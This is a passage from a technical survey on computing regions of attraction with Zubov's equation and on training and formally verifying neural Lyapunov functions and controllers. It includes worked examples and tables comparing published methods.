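The theorem also bounds the degree of V by 2q^(Nk-1), where q is the degree of f and the integers N and k depend on K, λ and how steep f is. This bound is far too large to guide a search. For the system above on the unit disc, with λ = 1 and the smallest K that works, it exceeds 2^100, although x^2 + y^2 is a Lyapunov function there and has degree 2. On larger discs K grows exponentially with the radius, so no single degree works for all of them.

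The theorem also guarantees only that -V' is positive, not that it passes an SOS test. In 2019 Hall listed as open the related question of whether a system with a polynomial Lyapunov function always has one, perhaps of higher degree, for which both V and -V' are sums of squares. The answer was known to be yes when all terms of f have the same degree.

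## Computing the whole region of attraction from Zubov's equation

The level at which a polynomial V stops working usually has little to do with the true boundary of the region of attraction. For example B, the quadratic and the quartic V both miss part of the cycle's interior. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov found a condition that singles out the whole region. He replaced the inequality V' < 0 with an equation for a function W:

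∇W(x) · f(x) = -ψ(x)(1 - W(x)).

The function ψ, chosen in advance, must be zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and above some positive constant outside any small ball around the equilibrium. By Zubov's theorem, an open set Ω containing the equilibrium is the region of attraction if and only if some continuous ψ and W satisfy this equation on Ω, with W(0) = 0, W strictly between 0 and 1 at every other state in Ω, and W tending to 1 at the boundary of Ω. Like ψ, W must stay above a positive constant outside any small ball around the equilibrium.

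### Why an equation gives the exact boundary

Let u = 1 - W. Along a trajectory, Zubov's equation becomes u' = ψu, so after time T

u(x(T)) = u(x(0)) · exp(∫ψ dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

Along a trajectory that starts inside Ω, u is positive and can only grow, so the trajectory stays away from the boundary, where u tends to 0. Since u can't exceed 1, the integral of ψ along the trajectory is at most -ln u(x(0)), however long the trajectory runs. Away from the equilibrium, ψ is above a positive constant, so the trajectory can spend only a limited time there, and it converges to the equilibrium.

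A trajectory that starts on the boundary, where u = 0, can't enter Ω, because u would have to become positive and multiplying zero by a finite factor gives zero. A trajectory that starts farther out would have to cross the boundary first, so it never reaches the equilibrium either.

The second half of this argument fails for the inequality V' < 0, which sets no rate at which V must decrease. A function can satisfy the inequality near the equilibrium but stop decreasing at a level well inside the region of attraction, even though trajectories that start beyond that level still converge.

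The equation also makes the domain easier to choose. If we set W = 1 outside the region of attraction, both sides of the equation are zero there. W therefore makes sense on any box, including |x| ≤ 1.2 for example A, where the extra equilibria prevent any function from satisfying the strict inequality.

For example A, x' = -x + x^3, choose ψ = 2x^2. The solution is W = x^2, since

W' = 2x(-x + x^3) = -2x^2(1 - x^2) = -ψ(1 - W).

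W reaches 1 exactly at -1 and 1, the ends of the region of attraction. The related function V = -ln(1 - W) = -ln(1 - x^2) satisfies V' = -2x^2, so its value at a starting point is the integral of 2x^2 over time along the trajectory from that point to 0. V is 0.29 at x = 0.5, 3.9 at 0.99 and 8.5 at 0.9999. The velocity is almost zero near 1, so a trajectory starting there stays nearby for a long time, and the integral grows by nearly 2 per unit of time until it moves away.

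### From accumulated cost to W

The same construction works in general. Choose a cost rate ω(x) that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and let V(x) be the integral of ω over all future time along the trajectory from x. In reinforcement learning, V is the value function of the policy. The remaining integral decreases at rate ω along the trajectory, so V' = -ω. V is finite exactly on the region of attraction and tends to infinity at its boundary. Anthony Vannelli and Mathukumalli Vidyasagar studied such functions in 1985 as maximal Lyapunov functions.

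A function that tends to infinity is hard to approximate numerically, so people compress V into the range from 0 to 1. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, derive the two usual transforms, both with a constant α > 0:

- W = 1 - exp(-αV) gives W' = α exp(-αV) V' = -αω(1 - W), so ψ = αω.
- W = tanh(αV) gives W' = α(1 - W^2)V' = -αω(1 + W)(1 - W), so ψ = αω(1 + W).

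In example A with ω = x^2, we have V = -(1/2) ln(1 - x^2). The first transform with α = 2 gives W = x^2 again, and the second with α = 1 gives W = x^2/(2 - x^2). Both equal 1 at x = ±1, so they give the same region of attraction, although their values inside it differ.

The cost integral has to converge near the equilibrium, and stability alone doesn't ensure this. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, give the example x' = -x^3. Every trajectory converges to 0, but so slowly that the integral of x^2 over time is infinite from any nonzero starting point. With ω = |x|^(5/2), the integral is finite and V = 2√|x|. If trajectories near the equilibrium converge exponentially, any ω with bounded slope there is enough.

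### Power series

The oldest way to solve the equation is to write V = V2 + V3 + V4 + ..., where Vk contains the terms of degree k, and match terms of equal degree in ∇V · f = -ω. If ω is quadratic, degree 2 gives the Lyapunov equation for the linearized system. Each higher degree k then gives linear equations for the coefficients of Vk, with the lower-degree terms already known. In example B, with ω = x1^2 + x2^2, degree 2 gives the quadratic V from earlier, the cubic term is zero, and degree 4 gives exactly the quartic terms that we added to this V in the previous section.

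Stopping the series at some degree leaves an error in V', so one must still find a level up to which the truncated V decreases. The number of coefficients also grows quickly, and with ten states V6 alone has 5,005. A polynomial also cannot tend to infinity at the boundary as V does, so Vannelli and Vidyasagar used quotients of polynomials, which can become infinite where the denominator vanishes. One of their examples was a two-machine power system. Liu and colleagues found in their later paper that the quotient reported for this system gave a smaller region than a degree-6 SOS polynomial, and their solver could not verify the quotient's sublevel set.

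### One simulation per state

Kang, Sun and Xu (2021), in *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation*, compute W separately for each state. They add a variable z that starts at 0 and grows at rate z' = ω(x), so z is the integral of ω along the trajectory so far. A standard solver then integrates the augmented system until z' drops below a small threshold or z exceeds a large number M. In the first case, the trajectory has practically reached the equilibrium, and W = tanh(αz). In the second, the algorithm treats the integral as infinite and sets W = 1.

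For example B, they chose M by computing z for 3,000 random starts. The costs of the converging trajectories were all below about 80, so they set M = 200, well above that range. They set α = 20/M because 1 - tanh(20) is about the rounding error of a computer. Each evaluation took 0.03 seconds. A trajectory whose cost exceeds M may still converge, but if M is large enough, the misclassified starts all lie in a thin layer along the boundary.

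This method needs no grid, which for 20 state variables would have 10^40 points at 100 points per axis. The simulations are separate, so they can run in parallel from any chosen initial states. Each converging trajectory also provides data at its later points, where the remaining cost is the total minus the cost so far.

Kang, Sun and Xu used such data to train a network for a model of the New England power grid with ten generators. Each generator has two state variables, a rotor angle and a speed. The equations contain only differences between angles, so turning all rotors by the same amount from one equilibrium gives another, and the equilibria form a line. They therefore chose to integrate |f(x)|^2/1000 along each trajectory, because it is zero at every equilibrium. They simulated 6,000 trajectories for training and 6,000 for validation, which gave about 28,000 data points in each set.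 The network had 16 hidden layers of 40 neurons.

On the validation data, the root-mean-square error of W was 0.002, which is impressive for 20 dimensions. The largest error was 0.0445, which matters near the boundary. If the network returns 0.97, an error that large means we cannot tell whether W is below 1. Kang and colleagues did not formally verify the network.

They also proved that, for a power system with m generators, some network with n neurons has an error below (C1 m^2 + C2) m/√n on a bounded set, where C1 and C2 don't depend on m. For a fixed error, the number of neurons needed therefore grows at most like m^6, rather than exponentially. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, and training may not find it.

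### Training a network on the equation itself

A network can also learn W from the equation. Such a physics-informed neural network is an ordinary network whose training loss measures how badly it violates a differential equation. Liu and colleagues add up three terms for a network W_N:

- The residual term is the mean square of ∇W_N · f + ψ(1 - W_N) at random states in a box.
- The boundary term penalizes deviations from the known values W(0) = 0 and W = 1 outside the region of attraction. If the region extends beyond the box, simulations supply the values of W on that part of the box's edge.
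- The data term compares W_N with values of W from simulations like those of Kang and colleagues.

The residual term requires no simulations, because a computer can evaluate the network's gradient exactly at any state. The loss is not convex, unlike an SOS program, so training may end in a poor local minimum, but the network can represent functions that a polynomial of moderate degree cannot.

The conference paper by Liu and colleagues compares the terms on example B. One network learned only from 90,000 simulated values, which took about half an hour to generate. A second learned from the equation at 90,000 states, and a third used the equation and 900 simulated values. The table shows the share of the true region that a solver could then certify and how long the solver took.

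| Training | Two layers of 10 | Two layers of 30 | Three layers of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated values only | 84.9% (46 s) | 92.5% (53 min) | 95.0% (14.3 h) |
| Equation only | 87.2% (24 s) | 91.6% (9 min) | 93.4% (2.3 h) |
| Equation and 900 simulated values | 87.5% (31 s) | 94.2% (14 min) | 96.3% (6.8 h) |

The combination certified the most at every network size, though only barely for the smallest network. Networks trained on the equation were also faster to verify than those trained on simulated values alone, probably because the residual term controls the gradient of W_N, which the decrease condition depends on, while the data term controls only the values of W_N.

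### Why a small residual is not a proof

Call the residual r. The trained network satisfies

W_N' = -ψ(1 - W_N) + r,

so W_N decreases only where r < ψ(1 - W_N). The right side tends to zero at the equilibrium, where ψ vanishes, and near the boundary, where W_N approaches 1. In both places even a tiny residual can make W_N rise.

The loss also averages over samples. If the mean squared residual over 90,000 states is 0.00001, one state could still have a residual of 0.95. The loss does not constrain the residual at states between the samples.

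Liu and colleagues prove an error estimate that connects the residual with the true solution. Suppose that |r| ≤ ε at every state outside a small ball around the equilibrium, and that W_N differs from W by at most ε_b on the edge of the box and on the surface of the ball. Then the difference between W_N and W outside the ball is at most a constant C, which tends to zero as ε and ε_b do. For the transform 1 - exp(-αV), their formula simplifies to

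C = the larger of ε/(αm) and ε_b,

where m is the smallest value of ω outside the ball. With ω = |x|^2, α = 2 and a ball of radius 0.1, a residual of 0.001 allows an error of 0.05.

The estimate justifies the training method, because a network that almost perfectly satisfies the equation and the boundary values cannot show a very different region. The estimate could also serve as a certificate, since W_N < 1 - C implies W < 1. But that would require bounding the residual over the whole box and the distance between W_N and W at the edges, where W is unknown.

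In practice, the decrease condition is verified instead with dReal, a solver that searches a continuous region for counterexamples using interval arithmetic. Linearization first certifies a small ellipse. The solver then checks that W_N falls at some minimum rate wherever c1 ≤ W_N ≤ c2, that the set W_N ≤ c1 lies inside the ellipse, and that the set W_N ≤ c2 does not touch the edge of the box. Together, these conditions ensure that every trajectory starting in the set W_N ≤ c2 enters the ellipse and converges.

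The ellipse can be small. In example B, the conference paper certifies the quadratic V only up to 0.29, far below the best level of 2.304, because it bounds the nonlinear terms crudely. This small ellipse is enough, because trajectories from the much larger set around it only need to reach it.

### How much of the region these networks certify

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that carries out these steps. The table combines that paper's results with those from the longer study of physics-informed networks. All networks had two hidden layers of 30 neurons and ran on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor. The times come from the longer study.

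| System | Network, longer study | Network, LyZNet paper | SOS, degree 6 | Training and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example B | 95.6% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 8 + 16 min |
| Example B with the damping term tripled | 85.1% | 85.2% | 70.9% | 8 + 7 min |
| Two-machine power system | 82.5% | 82.3% | 18.5% | 8 + 56 min |

On example B, the network does almost no better than a polynomial. It does better when the region has a more awkward shape or the dynamics are not polynomial. The comparison on the power system is somewhat unfair to SOS, though, because the SOS program used a Taylor expansion of the sine. Replacing sine and cosine with constrained new variables, as Papachristodoulou and Prajna did for their pendulum, would have kept the model exact. Liu and colleagues report that raising the degree of the polynomial did not seem to help.

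In theory, the level c2 could be arbitrarily close to 1. In the longer study, it reached 0.898, 0.640 and 0.742 for the three systems. A larger network could approximate W more closely, but the solver would take longer to check it.

The authors of LyZNet also tried another tool, Fossil 2.0, on example B. It certified a smaller region than their quadratic function did.

The largest system had 20 states and consisted of ten reversed Van der Pol oscillators, each weakly coupled to at most two others. Liu and colleagues trained a separate small network for each oscillator and verified the networks with a method that treats the coupling as a bounded influence between subsystems. Training took 7.6 hours and verification took 12.9 hours. The certified sets were larger than those from SOS, but the result depends on the weak coupling and doesn't show that the method can handle an arbitrary system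 with 20 states.

Verification can be much harder without such a decomposition. Liu and colleagues tried to certify just a quadratic V for a ten-state system, on the box where every coordinate lies between -10 and 10. The solver had no result after 12 hours when it treated the system as a whole, but it finished in two seconds when the system was split into five pairs of states. The quadratic function certified the best possible region for this system, and a neural network certified a smaller one.

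### Discrete time and forbidden states

Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, extend the method to systems that move in steps and must avoid certain states. They look for the starts from which the system converges without ever entering the forbidden set. The cost of a state is γ(x)ω(x), where the weight γ grows without bound toward the edge of the forbidden set and is infinite inside it. V is the sum of these costs along the trajectory, and W = 1 - exp(-V) satisfies

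1 - W(x) = exp(-γ(x)ω(x)) · (1 - W(f(x))).

Here f(x) is the next state. W is below 1 on the safe part of the region of attraction and nowhere else. An earlier equation for the same problem contained a minimum, which isn't smooth and makes training by gradient descent harder.

The equation has only one bounded solution that is continuous at 0 with W(0) = 0. For trajectories that converge or enter the forbidden set, the equation determines W directly. For a trajectory that stays safe but never converges, subtracting the equations for two solutions shows that their difference grows by the factor exp(γω) at every step. Away from the equilibrium this factor is at least some constant above 1, so any nonzero initial difference would grow without limit, which is impossible for bounded functions.

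The first test was example B, discretized with steps of 0.1, with a forbidden disc of radius 1/4 around (1, 1). The guarantee covers only the states at the steps. Near the disc the state moves about 0.14 per step, so the continuous system could still pass through the edge of the disc between steps.

Serry and colleagues also compared two verifiers, dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN, the second of which was built for neural networks. On a discretized two-machine power system, dReal took 58 minutes on a many-core processor, and alpha-beta-CROWN took five minutes on a graphics processor. On a four-state power system and a network with two layers of 50 neurons, dReal did not finish within seven days, but alpha-beta-CROWN verified the network.

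### How the computation goes wrong

The constant function W = 1 satisfies Zubov's equation everywhere, because its gradient and 1 - W are both zero. For ψ = αω, the equation has a family of wrong solutions. If W solves the equation, so does 1 - K(1 - W) for every number K, and all these functions equal 1 on the boundary of the region. Only the condition W(0) = 0, which applies at a single state, selects K = 1.

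Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. They studied a version of Zubov's equation for systems with disturbances, in which W is determined by the disturbance that maximizes the accumulated cost. On a disturbed version of example B, a network trained without simulated data was close to 1 everywhere outside a small neighborhood of the origin. Its loss was still low because it violated the equation only in that neighborhood. When they included 2,000 simulated values in the loss, the network's region closely matched the one from a grid-based method.

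Liu and colleagues trained on the equation alone without this collapse. A stronger condition at the equilibrium, which their conference paper recommends, may have prevented it. The condition keeps W between two bowl-shaped functions throughout a neighborhood of the equilibrium.

The danger probably grows with the dimension. Wang and colleagues also tested a system of ten equations, x_i' = -x_i + δx_i^2, with a disturbance δ between -1 and 1. The region of attraction is the cube where every coordinate lies between -1 and 1, and they sampled from the cube where every coordinate lies between -1.5 and 1.5. Only (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%, of such samples lie inside the region, and W = 1 is correct at all the others. They used 30,000 simulated values for this system, and the learned boundary was close to the true one in the two-dimensional slice they plotted, but they did not formally verify it.

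Even the right solution can be hard to use if α is badly chosen. In example A with ω = x^2, W = 1 - (1 - x^2)^(α/2). With α = 2, W reaches 0.99 at |x| = 0.995. With α = 20, it reaches 0.99 at |x| = 0.61, so W is almost flat from there to the boundary, and an error of 0.01 hides the boundary. Wang and colleagues likewise report that a steeper W tends to give smaller estimates and to be more sensitive to training errors. A very small α has the opposite drawback. With α = 0.5, W is still only 0.62 at x = 0.99 and rises to 1 by x = 1, where its slope is infinite, which a smooth network can't reproduce.

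When trajectories are slow, simulated data can take a long time to compute or be wrong. Close to the boundary, a trajectory may take a long time to turn toward the equilibrium, and Kang and colleagues note that the computation takes longer and longer there. Slow convergence at the equilibrium is worse because it can make the result wrong. For x' = -x^3 with ω = x^2, a simulation from x = 1 that stops once z' falls below 10^-6 would run until t = 500,000. It would give 6.9 for the integral of ω along the trajectory, although the true value is infinite.

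## Training a neural Lyapunov function together with its controller

The methods so far take the policy as given, so their certificates can cover at most that policy's region of attraction. An engineer who can still change the policy can train it together with V. Where V rises along trajectories, training can then correct either V or the action.

Example A shows how the region of attraction depends on the policy. Its plant is x' = x^3 + u, and with the policy u = -kx the region of attraction of 0 is |x| < √k, so a larger k gives a larger region. But if the actuator can only produce actions between -1 and 1, no policy can bring the state back to 0 from |x| ≥ 1, because |x|^3 is at least as large as any opposing action. If we clamp -kx to this range, every k ≥ 1 gives the largest possible region, (-1, 1).

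We can train this policy by hand. We keep V = x^2/2 and start with k = 0.25, so V' = x^4 - kx^2 is positive for |x| > 0.5. A search might find the violation at x = 0.7, where V' = 0.118. The derivative of V' with respect to k is -0.49 there, so a gradient step of size 1 raises k to 0.74, and V' at 0.7 becomes -0.12. The next search finds x = 1, where V' = 0.26. A second step raises k to 1.74, and V' is now negative at every state in (-1, 1) except 0.

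This is counterexample-guided training. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) applied it with a neural network as V, and later work made the policy a network too. The procedure is the same, but it trains hundreds of weights or more instead of one gain k. One chooses an architecture, writes a loss that measures violations, samples states, searches for violations, adds them to the training data and retrains. When the search finds no more violations, a formal verifier checks the result.

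### Conditions that hold by construction

With a suitable architecture, some of the Lyapunov conditions hold for every choice of weights, and training doesn't have to enforce them. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) - φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + R^T R)(x - x*)‖₁.

Here φ is a network with one output, x* is the target, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms are zero at x*. Elsewhere the first term is nonnegative, and the second is positive because every eigenvalue of εI + R^T R is at least ε, so the matrix maps no nonzero vector to zero. The absolute values leave V without a gradient at some points, but this is not a problem in discrete time.

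The policy has to output the right action at the target, since otherwise the target is not an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues ensure this with

π(x) = clamp(φ_π(x) - φ_π(x*) + u*, u_lo, u_up),

where φ_π is another network, u* is the action that holds the system at the target, and the clamp cuts the result off at the actuator's limits. At x* the two network terms cancel and leave u*.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong and colleagues report that the released code of Chang and colleagues forces the action to be zero at the target. That is right for an upright pendulum, but in the path-following example the vehicle needs a constant nonzero steering input to drive in a circle. The target is then not an equilibrium under this controller, and the certificate does not prove convergence to it. Controllers that Jiarui Wang and Mahyar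 Fazlyab released with a later method have the same defect. One of them outputs 0.37 instead of 0 at the target of a double integrator (x1' = x2, x2' = u), so the state accelerates away from it.

### Comparing network designs for V

A network with unrestricted weights can give V oddly shaped sublevel sets. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested whether more structure helps. One of their designs uses an input-convex network, which has only nonnegative weights between its hidden layers. Together with the nonlinearity max(0, z), this makes its output h a convex function of the state. They set

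V(x) = max(0, h(x) - h(0)) + ε|x|^2,

or add ε‖x‖₁ instead of the squared norm. Both versions are positive away from 0. Their sublevel sets are convex, so they cannot follow a region of attraction whose boundary curves inward.

Another design is V(x) = |G(x) - G(0)|^2 / 2, where G is a bi-Lipschitz network, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at least μ times and at most ν times the distance between the inputs. V therefore lies between μ^2|x|^2/2 and ν^2|x|^2/2, so the set V ≤ c contains a ball of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside a ball of radius √(2c)/μ. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, as in the main experiments, no point on the set's boundary is more than four times as far from the origin as another.

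The table shows the average certified area over five random seeds, with failed runs counted as zero. For the "expanded" columns, Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept the trained networks and verified successive rings around the training box until a check failed or the box reached a preset size.

| Design of V | Pendulum | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
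| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Plain network plus ε‖x‖₁ | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 9 |
| Input-convex plus ε\|x\|^2 | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16 |
| Input-convex plus ε‖x‖₁ | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13 |
| Bi-Lipschitz | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24 |
| Quadratic, not trained | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 56 |

The quadratic function beats every network except the bi-Lipschitz one, and on path tracking it certifies by far the largest expanded area. Its success shows that the results in these examples depend heavily on the policy. The bi-Lipschitz network probably does well because its sublevel sets are fairly round. The certified level has to stay below the smallest value of V just outside the box, so a long, thin sublevel set reaches the edge of the box while most of the box is still outside the set. In runs with a single seed, lowering ν from 2 to 1 made the sets rounder and raised the expanded area on the pendulum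 from 558 to 1,511.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, limit only how steep the networks can be. They set V(x) = F(x) - F(0), where F is a network whose output changes by at most γ per unit of distance. This makes V zero at the origin, but training has to make it positive elsewhere and a verifier has to check this. The steepness limit also bounds V's higher derivatives, which speeds up verification.

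Limiting the steepness of V does no harm in principle, because a Lyapunov function multiplied by a small positive number is still a Lyapunov function. But a very small limit makes V so flat that its gradients almost vanish, which makes training harder. Limiting the steepness of the policy can shrink the region from which it brings the state back to 0. In example A, a policy that is zero at 0 and has slope at most γ satisfies |u| ≤ γ|x|, so it cannot bring the state back from beyond |x| = √γ.

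Wei and colleagues also add a loss term that penalizes the standard deviation of V over the edge of the box, to encourage even sublevel sets. On a pendulum with a disturbing torque, they certified 75% of the box, compared with 29% for the older neural method of Chang and colleagues and 23% for a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). LQR is the linear policy that minimizes a quadratic cost for the linearized system. On a path-following task, they certified 64%, compared with 51% for LQR and 44% for the method of Chang and colleagues.

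### From solvers to gradient attacks

Chang and colleagues trained linear policies together with a neural Lyapunov function V, and used the solver dReal to find states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. dReal slows down quickly as the functions become more complex, and their method had trouble with systems of more than two state variables.

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used neural networks for both V and the policy. They searched for violations of the Lyapunov conditions with mixed-integer programming, which can represent a network with max(0, z) nonlinearities exactly by using a binary variable for each neuron. This method also requires piecewise linear dynamics, so they approximated the dynamics with a third network. A proof for the approximation carries over to the original system only if the approximation error can be bounded.

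In 2023, Junlin Wu and colleagues replaced this approximation with certified bounds on the original dynamics. The largest system their method worked on was a four-state cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart). They also reported success on a six-state aircraft model, but Yang and colleagues found that Wu's code skipped part of the box during verification. Training on the aircraft failed once this error was fixed.

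All three groups required V to decrease on an entire box, which can be impossible. In example A with |u| ≤ 1, training cannot remove every violation from the box |x| ≤ 1.2, because no allowed action brings the state back once |x| exceeds 1.

Yang and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement outside the region they wanted to certify. Let F(x) = V(next x) - (1 - κ)V(x), where κ is a small positive number that sets the desired rate of decrease. Let H(x) be the amount by which the next state lies outside the box, added up over the coordinates. The loss at a state x is

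max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + c0 H(x), ρ - V(x))),

with a positive weight c0. It is zero if V decreases fast enough and the next state stays in the box, or if V(x) ≥ ρ, which puts x outside the certified set. Training can thus deal with a hopeless state such as 1.1 by raising V there.

The certified set is the part of the box where V < ρ, and its boundary can include parts of the box's boundary. Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain over the older approach with the two-dimensional system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1uₜ, the policy uₜ = -xₜ and V = |x|². Each step shrinks the state by 10%, so every trajectory that starts in the square with corners (±1, ±1) stays there and converges. The older approach certifies only the largest disc in the square, with area 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square, with area 4.

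Their other change was to search for violations with projected gradient descent instead of a solver. The search starts from many random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and puts any state that leaves the box back on its edge. A graphics processor can do this for thousands of states at once. The search may miss violations, so it can't prove that there are none, but Yang and colleagues found it good enough to guide training, so the slow verifier only has to run afterwards.

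Each round of their training goes as follows. A gradient search finds the smallest value of V on the edge of the box, and ρ is set to a fixed multiple of it, larger than 1. A second search finds violations, which join the training data. The networks then train for several epochs (passes through the data) on the sum of three terms:

- the loss above, at all stored violations
- a penalty for chosen states that should lie in the region but have V > ρ
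- the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which keeps the networks from becoming too steep to verify

The box starts small and grows during training.

The new loss let Yang and colleagues train and formally verify a controller for a 2D quadrotor, a model of a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. When they imposed the condition on the whole box instead, the gradient search kept finding violations however long the networks trained.

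### Controllers that see only sensor readings

So far the policy has had access to the full state. Yang and colleagues also trained the first neural controllers with a formal stability proof that use only sensor readings, which is known as output feedback. An additional network, the observer, helps to update an estimate z of the state:

next z = f(z, u) + φ_obs(z, y - h(z)) - φ_obs(z, 0).

Here y is the measurement and h(z) is the measurement expected if z were the true state. If the estimate is exact, the two agree, the network terms cancel, and the next estimate is also exact. V depends on both the state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables, and it has to decrease as they evolve. During training, an extra loss term penalizes the observer's prediction errors, because without it the observer easily became unstable.

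One example was a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle. The motor's torque was at most a third of gravity's largest torque, so it can hold the pendulum still only within 19.5 degrees of upright. The other example was a quadrotor that keeps a constant height using six lidar beams, which measure distances to the ground. This problem has eight variables, four for the quadrotor's state and four for the estimation errors. In both examples only the initial state was uncertain, and the sensors had no noise.

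In the main experiments, V was the quadratic function (x - x*)^T (εI + R^T R)(x - x*) for these two systems and for the quadrotor with a fully known state. Only the policy and the observer were neural networks. Yang and colleagues note that quadratic functions are often easier to train, although neural ones can represent more shapes.

### Training on the verifier's own bounds

A network can be hard to verify even when every search for violations finds none. A verifier computes an upper bound on the violation over a small box of states. This bound is usually higher than the true maximum, so the verifier may have to split the box many times before it can prove that the box contains no violations. Training on individual states doesn't tighten these bounds.

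Example A with k = 0.74 shows the difference. On the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, V' = x^4 - kx^2 is at most -0.093. A simple bound takes the largest possible x^4 and the smallest possible x^2, which gives 0.130 - 0.16k = 0.011. This bound is positive, so it doesn't prove that V' is negative. Raising k above 0.81 makes the bound negative. Splitting the interval at 0.5 also works, giving bounds of about -0.056 and -0.055 on the two halves.

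*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both remedies. The training data are small boxes that cover the whole domain. The loss consists of the verifier's upper bound on the violation in each box where this bound is positive, plus a small term for violations found by a gradient search. The bound is differentiable with respect to the weights, so gradient descent can lower it. After every epoch, the algorithm takes each box whose bound is still positive and splits it in two along the coordinate that reduces the loss the most. On the output-feedback quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 44,000 to 20 million, and 94% of them needed no further splitting at the end of training.

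The final verification can start from these boxes instead of the whole domain. The table compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues. Total time includes training.

| System | Certified volume, Yang | Certified volume, Shi | Verification, Yang | Verification, Shi | Total time, Yang | Total time, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
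| Path tracking | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| 2D quadrotor | 3.3 | 54 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.2 h | 1.5 h |
| 2D quadrotor, output feedback | 6.7 × 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-6 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

On the output-feedback quadrotor, verification was over 11 times faster and the region was 164 times larger. The speedup depends on reusing the training boxes. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Training took two hours instead of 7.5 minutes.

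The factor of 164 is a ratio of volumes in eight dimensions, which corresponds to a region 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The new region fills only about 0.1% of the box. However, V is quadratic here, so the region is an ellipsoid, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside an eight-dimensional box with its axes along the box's sides fills just 1.6% of it.

### Estimating the region first and refining it afterwards

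A fixed box also limits the certificate, which cannot extend beyond it. But if the box is too large, almost all random samples lie outside the region of attraction. Li and colleagues address both problems with a two-stage method for continuous-time systems. The first stage produces a rough V and a policy that mostly works, and the second removes the remaining violations.

V is a neural network with a sigmoid output, which keeps its value between 0 and 1. The first stage of training pushes V toward a solution of Zubov's equation, so the states with V below a level c close to 1 serve as a running estimate of the region of attraction. This stage repeats four steps.

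1. **Sample on both sides of the estimated boundary.** Gradient descent moves one batch of random states into the set V ≤ c and another toward V = 1. Training only on states outside the estimate could make the region collapse, and training only on states inside would give it no reason to grow.

2. **Fit V.** The loss includes the residual of Zubov's equation and a comparison with simulated costs. It also pushes V toward 0 at the target and toward 1 on the edge of a box twice as large as the current one.

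3. **Improve the policy.** With V held fixed, gradient descent changes the policy so that V falls faster along trajectories.

4. **Update the box.** Every so often, the algorithm simulates trajectories from inside the estimate. It keeps those that converge, sets the box to the farthest values they reach in each coordinate, and enlarges it by a fixed factor.

The simulated costs in step 2 would normally require following each trajectory until it converges. Li and colleagues follow it only for a short time T and let the network supply the rest:

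W(x) = tanh(a · (cost up to time T) + arctanh(W(x(T)))).

This works because W = tanh(aV), where the total cost V is the cost up to time T plus the remaining cost from x(T). The Bellman equation in reinforcement learning splits the value function in the same way. We can check the formula on the closed loop x' = -x + x^3 with cost rate x^2 and a = 1, where the solution is known to be W = x^2/(2 - x^2). A trajectory from 0.9 reaches 0.5 after 1.27 units of time, at a cost of 0.686. The remaining cost is 0.144, since W(0.5) = 0.143, so the formula gives tanh(0.686 + 0.144) = 0.681, which matches the exact W(0.9).

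During training, W(x(T)) is only the network's current estimate, so its errors enter the training target. As with Zubov's equation, only the value at the target state identifies the right solution, so the loss needs a separate term for that value. In practice, even T = 0.01 seconds helped.

Updating the box matters because a trajectory can move far away before it converges. A double integrator with |u| ≤ 1 needs a distance of v^2/2 to stop from speed v, so at speed 7 it travels 24.5 units before it can turn back. In one run, the box for this system grew from ±1 in both coordinates to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in velocity.

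The second stage is counterexample-guided training as before. A gradient search looks for states between two levels of V where V rises, and only the worst violations stay in the stored set. Another loss term keeps V nearly constant at the target and on the edge of the box, so that removing violations doesn't change the shape of the region much. V is not exactly 0 at the target, so the lower level has to be slightly above the value of V there. For the systems with up to four state variables, the set below that level was less than 0.1% of the region.

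### How much larger the regions are

Li and colleagues trained each system with five random seeds and report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, but their averages show a smaller advantage on some two-state systems. The baselines below are the best results Li and colleagues obtained with the methods of Wu, Yang and Shi.

| System | States | Best baseline | Two-stage method | Ratio | Evidence for the two-stage result |
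|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | formal proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator with control | 2 | 20 | 58 | 2.9 | formal proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | formal proof |
| Path tracking, large steering range | 2 | 24 | 122 | 5.1 | formal proof |
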